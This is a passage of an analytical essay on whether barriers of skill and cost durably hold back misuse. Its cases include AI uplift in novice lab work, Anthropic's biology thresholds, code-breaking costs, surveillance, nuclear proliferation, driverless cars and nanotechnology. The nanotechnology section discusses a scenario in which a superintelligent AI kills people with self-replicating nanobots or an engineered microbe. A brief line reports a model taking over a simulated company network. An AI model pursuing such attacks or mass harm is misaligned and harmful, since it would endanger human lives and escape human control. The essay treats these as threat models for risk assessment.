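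Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to do it. That supports Brent and McKelvey. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA. The chat records show that models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which was probably one reason. These errors have little to do with tacit knowledge, and newer models may well avoid them. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models, released since the trial, that make far fewer such errors.

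Other findings support the traditional view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a movement. People in the AI group thought the models were less helpful in the eighth week than they had in the second, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial also did not require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, as a real programme would. But it may have understated how much AI could help, because participants had only four hours of training in using it and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, though, so it isn't obvious that more effort with the same models would have changed much. The models are now more than a year old, which in this field makes the result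 a baseline for comparison but a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI today.

### What forecasters expected

Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show how these results compare with what people had expected. The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

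Most of the experts thought that would happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the institute's researchers and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. Those experts had put an event that was months away at least five years too late. This is a much clearer case than Wilbur Wright's of specialists overestimating how long an obstacle would last, because the experts wrote down their dates in advance.

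Respondents to the second survey made the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the novice trial before anyone knew it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table compares their median forecasts for completing the three core tasks with the result and with the figures Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

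| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

Nearly everyone expected too much of both the novices and the AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, perhaps because people who mastered a technique long ago forget how hard it was to learn. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. But the fact that these specialists underrated the difficulty is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that people who struggle with a problem every day overrate it.

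The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the first, experts said the annual risk would rise fivefold if an AI passed the virology test. The second took place after o3 had passed it, yet the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels and exact wording differed, but either the second group had not heard about o3's result or they did not think a test score mattered that much. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

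The forecasters expected little from a repeat of the trial. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These figures look low given the test scores but about right as an extrapolation from the trial. The record of the same institute's panels gives no strong reason to trust either forecast.

Experts in the first survey also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell back to 0.4% if AI companies guarded their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So even experts who took the loss of the skill barrier seriously thought deliberate safeguards could make up for most of it.

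### Why a test score and bench work can come apart

A written test measures the part of the work that improves fastest. A developer can raise the score with one new model, but a novice still has to wait days for cells to grow before finding out that they have died. The test questions also use expert language and describe the problem clearly, whereas a beginner with a cloudy flask may not know that anything is wrong, let alone which detail to mention. Experts would therefore get the most out of the answers, even though they need them least.

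Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of getting correct advice and a 10% chance of carrying out correct advice, for a 4% chance of success. A model that doubles the chance of getting correct advice raises this to 8%, a difference that a trial of 153 people would probably miss. If practice or better equipment raised the chance of carrying out correct advice to 50%, the same model would raise success from 20% to 40%, which the trial would be much more likely to detect. A trial that finds little benefit from better advice therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit for people who already have the skill or equipment to use it.

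Repeating the trial with current models and the same tasks, but for longer so that more people finish, could show whether information or manual skill was the main bottleneck. If it was information, success at assembling DNA should rise sharply, because the 2025 models gave bad answers about that task. If it was manual skill, the AI group should reach the hands-on steps sooner but fail at them about as often as before. Adding a group with several weeks of ordinary laboratory training would show whether AI helps people more if they already have some skill. Recording whether each failure came from a wrong decision or a botched movement would also help, because this cannot be told from final success rates.

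People could also get around the obstacle in ways that no trial of unaided novices would detect, such as paying a firm to do the difficult part or using a machine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new technologies do not remove the barrier because they need new kinds of expertise themselves, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. This is a real reason to expect the barrier to persist, and it was a fair description of biological software that only specialists could run. The argument is weaker if AI can supply the new expertise too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents on specialised biological software and found that they could choose tools and begin to operate them. The researchers did not establish that the agents could design anything with the tools, and recommended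 testing that next.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs without waiting for such trials. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

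The CB-1 judgement is consistent with the novice trial. The model was a year newer, and Anthropic treats a danger as present unless it can rule the danger out, whereas Hong and colleagues needed positive evidence of an effect. CB-2 itself rests on a friction argument, that scarce expertise is the obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the version of CB-2 Anthropic had introduced in August covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and worried that this leaves out other routes to the same weapon.

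An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but found the evidence thin. The judgement rested mostly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. On one automated test, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had two or three hours, worth $150 to $250 each. A larger token budget might have improved the model's score. The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although it had arranged outside checks in other areas.

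Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work participants produced with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

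Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would warn of a sudden change, and he asked what score would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. His doubt is reasonable, since the Firefox tests showed that sudden changes happen. The scores have also been rising in moderate steps, and a panel that finds each model a bit better than the last has no obvious point at which to stop.

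People would still have to do laboratory work with a biological equivalent, and that might be enough to stop a lone beginner for a while. But CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which can hire technicians and give them time to practise. Their main shortage is the judgement of a few experts, which a model can supply in writing.

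## How fast cost barriers have fallen: codes, files and surveillance

Nobody has a good measure of how fast laboratory skill is becoming easier to acquire. Obstacles that are mainly a matter of cost are better documented, because people recorded estimates at the time and others later paid the actual cost. Three such obstacles have long histories: the cost of breaking a code, of sending a large file, and of following a person. All three costs fell, so these cases show how quickly a cost barrier can fall but not how often that happens.

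### RSA-129

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, an encryption method that depends on two large secret prime numbers. The product of the two is public, and anyone who can factor it into the original primes can read the messages. That August, *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit product, now called RSA-129, with an encrypted message and offered $100 to the first person to decode it. The inventors were confident that "with such a huge modulus the message will never be recovered". Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years.

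The message stayed secret for 17 years, until Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the number on 2 April 1994. They describe the effort in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, a paper named after the decoded message. About 600 volunteers ran their program on more than 1,600 machines, and a few massively parallel computers did another fifth of the work. The main stage took less than 220 days.

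Rivest's estimate allowed for much faster computers but not for better mathematics. He assumed a machine that could multiply two such numbers and reduce the result in a billionth of a second, which Atkins and colleagues roughly rated at about 86,000 times the speed of a good 1994 workstation. They calculated that, with a newer method, this machine would have a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had said. Rivest could not remember how he had reached his figure. The team suspected that he had used the best method with a published running time and miscounted the zeros, but the corrected figure, 4 quadrillion years, would have seemed just as conclusive.

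Pooling computers also helped, though much less. One workstation using the team's method would have needed about 120 years, so sharing the work made it about 200 times faster. The volunteers would have made almost no progress with the methods of 1977.

Many businesses then relied on 512-bit RSA numbers, which have about 155 digits. Extrapolating from their own method, the researchers estimated that factoring one would take at least 500,000 mips years (a mips year is what a standard minicomputer of the late 1970s could do in a year). They said a newer method would probably do better and that it was wiser not to make a firm prediction. Five years later, in 1999, another team factored a 512-bit number in less than 10,000 mips years, according to Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), so the extrapolation was at least 50 times too high.

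### The DES cipher

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Lenstra and Verheul knew of no published attack substantially faster than trying every key, so better mathematics played almost no part in making DES cheaper to break.

In August 1976 a government workshop estimated the cost of a machine for finding DES keys. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) concluded that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Whitfield Diffie, who attended, disagreed. He and Martin Hellman had sketched a $20 million machine that would find a key in ten hours on average, at about $5,000 per key, and they feared that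 the price per key might fall to $50 within ten years. They wanted keys of 128 to 256 bits, but the government kept the length at 56 bits.

The workshop's date was a reasonable forecast, since nobody is publicly known to have run such a machine by 1990. But it failed as reassurance because people kept using DES after that date, and a survey in late 1997 found the cipher in more than 700 products.

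By then officials had their own reason to call DES strong. They wanted makers of encryption products to build in a way for the government to read messages, and argued that the police could not read them otherwise. EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of a 1998 book by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reprints some of their testimony. In June 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency, told a House committee that 78,000 computers had needed 96 days to break one message, and that a 64-bit key would have taken them 7,000 years. But 64 bits give only 256 times as many keys as DES's 56, so the correct figure was about 67 years. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that the FBI obviously did not have the resources needed to break a message, which he described as 14,000 ordinary computers working for four months.

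Four months after Litt's testimony, EFF announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. The officials had counted general-purpose computers, which are badly suited to DES. EFF used about 1,500 custom chips, each with 24 small circuits that each tried 2.5 million keys a second. Michael Wiener had designed a similar machine in 1993, described in *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994), but had not built it. It would have cost $1 million and would have found a key in 3.5 hours on average.

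Earlier in 1998, volunteers pooling their computers had broken a DES message in 39 days. Diffie pointed out that a spy could not use this method, because nobody can hide an internet collaboration on that scale. A spy could use a machine in a locked room secretly.

### Estimating a halving time

If a cost starts at C and halves every h years, then after t years it is C × 2^(−t/h). It reaches a budget B when

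C × 2^(−t/h) = B, which gives t = h × log₂(C/B).

Suppose an attack costs 100 times what an attacker can spend. The cost must halve about 6.64 times (log₂ 100) before the attacker can afford it. That takes 2.2 years if the cost halves every four months, 6.6 years if it halves every year, and 13.3 years if it halves every two years. If the starting cost is ten times higher, the wait grows by only about 3.3 halving times, but an error in the halving time changes the whole wait in proportion.

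DES is a good test of how well anyone can measure h. The price of a machine to break it fell from the $20 million Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 to EFF's budget of $210,000 in 1998, a factor of 95. That is 6.6 halvings in 21 years, or one every 3.2 years. But EFF's machine was slower. It would take about four and a half days on average, against 12 hours for the 1977 design. EFF was lucky to find the key in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys.

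Half as much hardware takes twice as long, so price multiplied by search time is a fairer measure. The table converts this into a cost per key by assuming every machine runs for 40,000 hours, roughly what Diffie's $5,000 implies. The first two designs are as Lenstra and Verheul report them.

| Machine | Price | Average search | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 (design) | $20 million | 12 hours | $6,000 |
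| Diffie's correction, 1980 (design) | $50 million | 2 days | $60,000 |
| Wiener, 1993 (design) | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $88 |
| EFF, 1998 (built) | $210,000 | 109 hours | $570 |

From the first row to the last, the cost per key fell only about tenfold, which makes h 6.2 years. Starting from Diffie's correction instead gives 2.7 years, and stopping at Wiener's design gives 1.4. Adjusting for inflation would make the fall faster in each case. EFF's machine was also expensive for its speed because it was small. Lenstra and Verheul cite the view that, at this scale, doubling the budget would have quadrupled the speed.

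Even a well-documented case gives a halving time anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2 years, so a hundredfold gap would take 9 to 41 years to close. The 2.7-year figure seems the most sensible of the three, because it starts from a design its own author had corrected and ends with a machine that somebody built. Diffie's warning that the price would fall from $5,000 to $50 in ten years implied a halving every 18 months. By the table's figures, the price did fall, but his date was more than a decade too early.

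All this evidence comes from published machines. Lenstra and Verheul repeat a story that someone approached Wiener after his 1993 talk and offered him a similar machine, five years old, at 85% of the cost. If the offer wasn't a joke, someone had secretly built such a machine by about 1988, before the workshop's date of 1990.

### Key lengths with an expiry date

Lenstra and Verheul built this kind of decline into their advice. They asked users to choose the year until which a secret must stay secret, then worked out how long a key that would take. As a benchmark they assumed that DES had been good enough for business until 1982. They expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every 18 months and attackers' budgets to double every ten years. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a cipher like DES needs

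56 + (year − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits,

or about one more bit every 16 months. For 2020 that comes to 86 bits.

For RSA, they made a further allowance because factoring methods kept improving. Over the previous 25 years, better methods had helped about as much as faster hardware, so they added another halving every 18 months. Adding the rates for hardware, factoring methods and attackers' budgets gives 1/1.5 + 1/1.5 + 1/10, or 1.43 halvings a year, so the cost of an attack relative to what attackers can afford halves about every eight months. Their recommended minimum for RSA rises from 1,028 bits in 2002 to 1,881 in 2020 and 4,047 in 2050.

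Lenstra and Verheul did not treat current technical difficulties as lasting protection. For example, the last stage of factoring was hard to divide among many computers, but they thought it imprudent to allow shorter RSA keys for that reason, because the difficulty was unlikely to last. They called relying on such a problem for security "wishful thinking". The first public break of a 512-bit key had come only in 1999, but they did not conclude from this that 1,024-bit keys must be safe for years, because unpublished work was probably well ahead.

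Recommended key lengths still normally come with an end date. According to *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020), a page that collects official advice, the American standards agency recommends RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits until 2030, and its German counterpart recommends at least 3,000 bits until 2026.

Cryptographers can plan this way because lengthening a key adds little computation for the user and a great deal for the attacker. The RSA keys recommended for 2040 are about three times as long as a 1,024-bit key and 9 to 27 times slower to use, but faster processors should more than make up for the slowdown. Few other cost barriers have a setting that the defender can increase every year.

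### Music and film files

Nobody could make songs larger to keep them slow to download. A CD stores sound at 1.4 million bits a second, so a four-minute track takes up 42MB. The MP3 format, which spread in the second half of the 1990s, cut that to about an eleventh by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice. The table shows how long different files took to download at a connection's full speed.

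| File | Size | 28.8 kilobit modem (1994) | 56 kilobit modem (1998) | 1.5 megabit broadband (early 2000s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song from a CD | 42MB | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| The same song as an MP3 | 3.8MB | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Film compressed to fit on a CD | 700MB | 2.3 days | 28 hours | 1 hour |
| Film on a single-layer DVD | 4.7GB | 15 days | 7.8 days | 7 hours |

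In 1994 a record company could reasonably think that songs were too big to send over the internet. Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers, appeared in June 1999, when a song took nine minutes to download on a good modem. Films still looked too big, since a DVD would have taken more than a week on the same modem. But by 2000 people were compressing films to fit on a CD. At a New York trial that year over DVD-copying software, an expert witness for the studios described swapping one film for another with a stranger online, which had taken about six hours. BitTorrent, released in 2001, split the work of sending a film among everyone downloading it.

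Sending large files became easier for much the same reasons as breaking codes. Connections got faster, as chips had, and compression reduced the amount of data to send, as better factoring methods had reduced the computation needed. But the original files never shrank. Blu-ray discs, which arrived in 2006, hold at least 25GB, so the claim that a perfect copy of a film was too big to send stayed true for longer. Most people who copied films accepted lower quality to get a smaller file, much as people now round a model's weights to fewer bits.

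### The cost of following a person

For most of the twentieth century, police who wanted to know where someone went had to follow them, and the expense limited how many people they followed. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed police to track a car on public roads with a radio beeper that they could detect only from nearby. The defendant warned that this would permit round-the-clock surveillance of anybody. The Court replied that there would be time enough to consider dragnet methods if they ever occurred.

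Long-term surveillance became practical within 30 years. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, but five of them based the ruling on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and the other three, thought this missed the point. If the government persuaded carmakers to fit a tracker in every car, nobody would have to attach anything, and the majority's theory would give no protection.

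Alito focused on the length of the monitoring. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important case could have justified that. In effect, this friction had protected privacy as a law would, so nobody had needed to write one. When GPS made tracking cheap, the protection disappeared without any legislature deciding to remove it.

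Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). An FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. Following someone covertly takes around five agents. Gizmodo's *It’s Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* and The Verge's *Cellphone surveillance costs $5 per hour, according to report* give the estimates for cars, GPS and phones.

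| Method | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 |
| Covert pursuit by car | Up to $275 |
| GPS device | Over $200 less than pursuit by car |
| Phone tracking | About $5, falling to $0.04 |

The range for phones probably reflects the length of the investigation. Bankston and Soltani averaged each cost over one, seven and 28 days, and a method with a set-up charge gets cheaper per hour the longer it runs. At the highest and lowest rates in the table, following someone for four weeks would cost about $185,000 by car and $27 by phone.

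These figures leave out equipment and the time spent studying the results. That is reasonable for comparing what one more investigation costs the police, but it obscures why phone tracking is so cheap. Phone companies and their customers had already paid for the network and the handsets, for reasons unrelated to police work. The old method did not get cheaper, because agents still have to be paid by the hour. Since costs did not decline steadily, a halving time fitted to these numbers would be misleading.

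Bankston and Soltani proposed that when a new technique is ten times cheaper than the previous one, courts should presume that it violates people's expectation of privacy. They drew on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who had argued that costs like these act as unwritten rights and that lawmakers should replace them as they vanish. The *Jones* ruling restored some of the cost, because in many cases the FBI then went back to using teams of six to eight agents instead of GPS devices. But a court acts only after someone has used the new method and someone else has objected, whereas Lenstra and Verheul's schedule works in advance.

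Tracking has since come closer to Alito's example of a device in every car. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, the private company Flock Safety scans 20 billion vehicles a month and puts the results in a searchable national database. Police can use such records to look up where a car has been without deciding beforehand to follow it.

### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

The formula for h assumes a steady decline. DES came closest to this, since chips improved every year and nobody found a shortcut. In the other cases, a new method removed much of the cost at once. A method that cuts the cost by a factor of J immediately shortens the wait by h × log₂(J) years. For a hundredfold gap and a halving time of two years, a saving as large as MP3's would shorten the wait from 13.3 years to 6.4.

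A smooth curve can summarize progress fairly when there are many jumps, but it is a poor guide where advances are rare. Lenstra and Verheul list about fifteen separate advances in factoring and related problems since the early 1970s, and a steady halving every 18 months described their combined effect well enough to plan by. Attacks on the general form of elliptic-curve encryption, which uses a different mathematical structure, had made almost no progress since 1978. That could have meant that the problem was hard or that nobody had yet had the right idea. Lenstra and Verheul left the question open, and for 2020 they recommended 161-bit keys to users who expected no progress and 188-bit keys to those who preferred to allow for progress at the rate seen in factoring. In 2026, AI systems overturned several assumptions about computational hardness that had stood for years.

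They also warned that a single new insight might break elliptic-curve cryptography, in which case 188 bits would be no safer than 161. In the 1980s, a new kind of attack had suddenly broken the knapsack systems, a popular family of ciphers.

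## Obstacles that have lasted, and why

Breaking codes, sending films and following people became cheap, but other obstacles remained despite confident predictions that they would soon fall, and anyone who relied on them was right for decades. A few hand-picked cases can't show how often obstacles last, but they can show why these ones did, and a defender of the persistence premise has to give that kind of explanation.

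### Nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told a news conference that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a later answer, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012), he raised the possibility of as many as 25 in the 1970s. By 1975 there were six, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having the bomb, or seven with India, which had exploded one device. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

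Kennedy's forecast had a condition that people often leave out when they quote it. RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021) reports that he said there might be ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful". He was talking about negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, and the main powers signed a partial ban that August. The low number of nuclear powers today therefore doesn't show that he was wrong, since a warning can look foolish afterwards because people acted on it.

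Technical difficulty explains part of the gap. Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes a large plant, years of work and experienced engineers. But this obstacle has shrunk since 1963. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards, have replaced the huge wartime plants and use a small fraction of the electricity. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium for civilian purposes, so technical difficulty can't be the main reason they have no bomb.

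Governments deliberately created much of the remaining obstacle to acquiring nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits nearly every other country to forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries responded by restricting sales. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, and its promise to defend its allies gives them less reason to want their own bombs. Sanctions damage the economies of countries that go ahead anyway. These measures have sometimes failed. Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

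The technical and political obstacles also support each other. A government that needs a large plant and several years to build a nuclear bomb gives inspectors something to find and diplomats time to respond. The delay helps only if someone is watching, just as a rate limit helps a company only if someone is monitoring the network. The same treaty would achieve very little if a bomb could be made in a garage in a week.

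A Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, showed how much one insider could weaken the technical obstacle to building nuclear weapons. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. The network ended after the authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003.

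Khan's customers got very different results. Iran and North Korea had engineers who could make the centrifuges work, and both went on to enrich uranium. Libya had money and crates of parts but never got more than a few centrifuges running, which fits what scholars say about tacit knowledge. Khan spared his customers the work of inventing a design and finding suppliers, but they still needed skill and had to avoid detection. Of the three, only North Korea has built a bomb, and it made its first ones from its own plutonium.

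Someone who predicted in 1963 that most countries would still lack nuclear weapons in sixty years would have been right. But the difficulty of building them would have been a poor basis for the prediction, and a government that thought they were too hard to build would have had no reason to pay for inspections meant to stop their spread.

### Driverless cars

Companies spent tens of billions of dollars on building driverless cars, and nobody was trying to stop them. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be using the cars within five years. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, hoped in 2015 that his eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service by 2021 using cars with no steering wheel, and the president of Lyft expected most of his company's rides to be autonomous within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million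 robotaxis in 2020.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By early 2026 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. The sceptics of 2015 were right for about a decade, but it is now wrong to say that a driverless service is impossible. Forecasts about scale were much less accurate than forecasts that a service would exist, since humans still drive on nearly all car journeys.

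Rare situations explain much of the delay in self-driving cars. Suppose a driver meets a particular odd event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, once in 100,000 miles. A 100-mile demonstration then has about one chance in a thousand of including it, so a car that can't cope with it will still look excellent. But if there are a thousand kinds of odd event, all equally rare, the car will meet one of them every 100 miles on average. Engineers can fix common problems quickly, but each later problem takes more driving to discover, and fixing it removes a smaller share of the failures.

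Proving a car safe is slow for the same reason. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate r, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/r. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

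Two failures in San Francisco illustrate the problem. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's designers had prepared its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they had not prepared for hundreds of dark lights together. The cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests came in at once that cars stood blocking the streets.

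Waymo also avoided part of the obstacle. Its cars serve areas that the company has mapped and tested, and they can get advice from people. That is easier than driving anywhere, which is what many of the forecasts were about.

People often cite driverless cars as a reason to expect AI to arrive late in general. The comparison is good only where a single failure would seriously harm whoever is running the system. One model took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. That success rate would be far too low for driving a taxi, but it is enough for an attacker who can try ten times and needs to succeed only once.

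### Molecular nanotechnology

In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Forty years later nobody has publicly demonstrated one. The idea still comes up in arguments about AI because Yudkowsky has used it as an example of how a superintelligent system might kill everyone. *grey goo is unlikely* quotes a version in which the system makes "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, build themselves from elements in the air, spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and "strike on a timer".

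The most thorough reply about the laboratory work was *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. Titotal works on simulations at this scale, claimed some understanding of the subject but no special expertise, and consulted Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about the experiments. The review covered how the method is supposed to work, how far researchers had got, how much machine learning might speed them up, and whether an AGI could complete the work quickly.

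The method, diamondoid mechanosynthesis, uses a very fine tip, like the probe of a microscope that can detect single atoms, to press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until a bond forms. Repeating this would build a diamond-like structure. Theorists had simulated tips and reactions in detail, but when the review appeared no laboratory had built a diamond structure this way. The closest results were with silicon. In 2003, for example, researchers at Osaka University used a tip to pull a single atom out of a silicon surface and put one back. Such experiments need a very good vacuum and usually extreme cold. They also need the last few atoms of the tip to be in the right arrangement, but researchers can hardly see that arrangement, and it can change whenever the tip touches something.

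Speed is another problem. A cubic micrometre of diamond, about the size of a small bacterium, contains roughly 176 billion atoms. A single tip that placed one atom a second would take about 5,600 years to build it. Drexler answers that the machines would copy themselves, so the number of tips would grow exponentially, but somebody has to build the first machine without help from copies.

titotal concluded that an AI was very unlikely to get from there to working nanobots in a short time. One critic called this beside the point, because the record of human laboratories doesn't tell us what a far more capable designer could do. titotal answered that the difficulties obviously matter when judging this particular weapon, and that the review had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. I​n that exchange the critic has a point about design and a weaker one about experiment. A better designer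 would waste fewer attempts, but no amount of thought makes a tip's last atoms visible, and it would still have to find out what real surfaces do.

Another weakness of the review is that only a few groups, with modest budgets, have ever worked on building diamond this way. Some of the world's richest companies worked on driverless cars for a decade without solving the problem, which is good evidence that it was hard. Slow progress by a handful of researchers could mean either that a problem is very hard or that it has been neglected.

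Defenders of the scenario also say that diamondoid machines are only an example. They argue that the example sets a minimum for what a clever enemy could do, because chemistry allows materials much stronger than the proteins that living things use. This makes the scenario difficult to test, because failures of the example no longer count against it. But they are right that the larger fear doesn't depend on diamondoid machines. An AI system trying to kill people could use an engineered microbe, and a friction argument about nanobots doesn't address that risk.

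A more ambitious objection is that the machines are impossible. *grey goo is unlikely* repeats the chemist Richard Smalley's 2003 argument against Drexler. To control the atoms in a reaction, a machine must surround them with many other atoms in a complicated, moving arrangement, so it needs "something very much like an enzyme". Smalley added that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. Drexler replied that his design instead used reactive molecules held in place mechanically in a vacuum. Neither man could point to an experiment that settled the question. Even if Smalley was right, enzymes exist, and Yudkowsky's scenario begins with ordinary proteins that build the next stage. AI has made designing proteins much easier, but no known enzyme builds diamond, so the hardest step in the scenario is no easier than before.

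### Barriers that looked mathematical

A limit that appears to come from mathematics may be less reliable than it seems. Three well-known limits of this sort were overturned in October 2026, and all three turned out to be assumptions that nobody had proved.

The best known obstacle concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The formula is true when every clause is true. Trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ, and later work lowered the base to about 1.307. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that the base could not keep falling towards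 1. Under ETH, there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations in the last week of October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI's version, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives it, runs in time proportional to

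2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

multiplied by a much smaller factor, where C is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for any c, however small. The proofs soon got easier to follow. Simplified versions appeared within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary one in 18 pages, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

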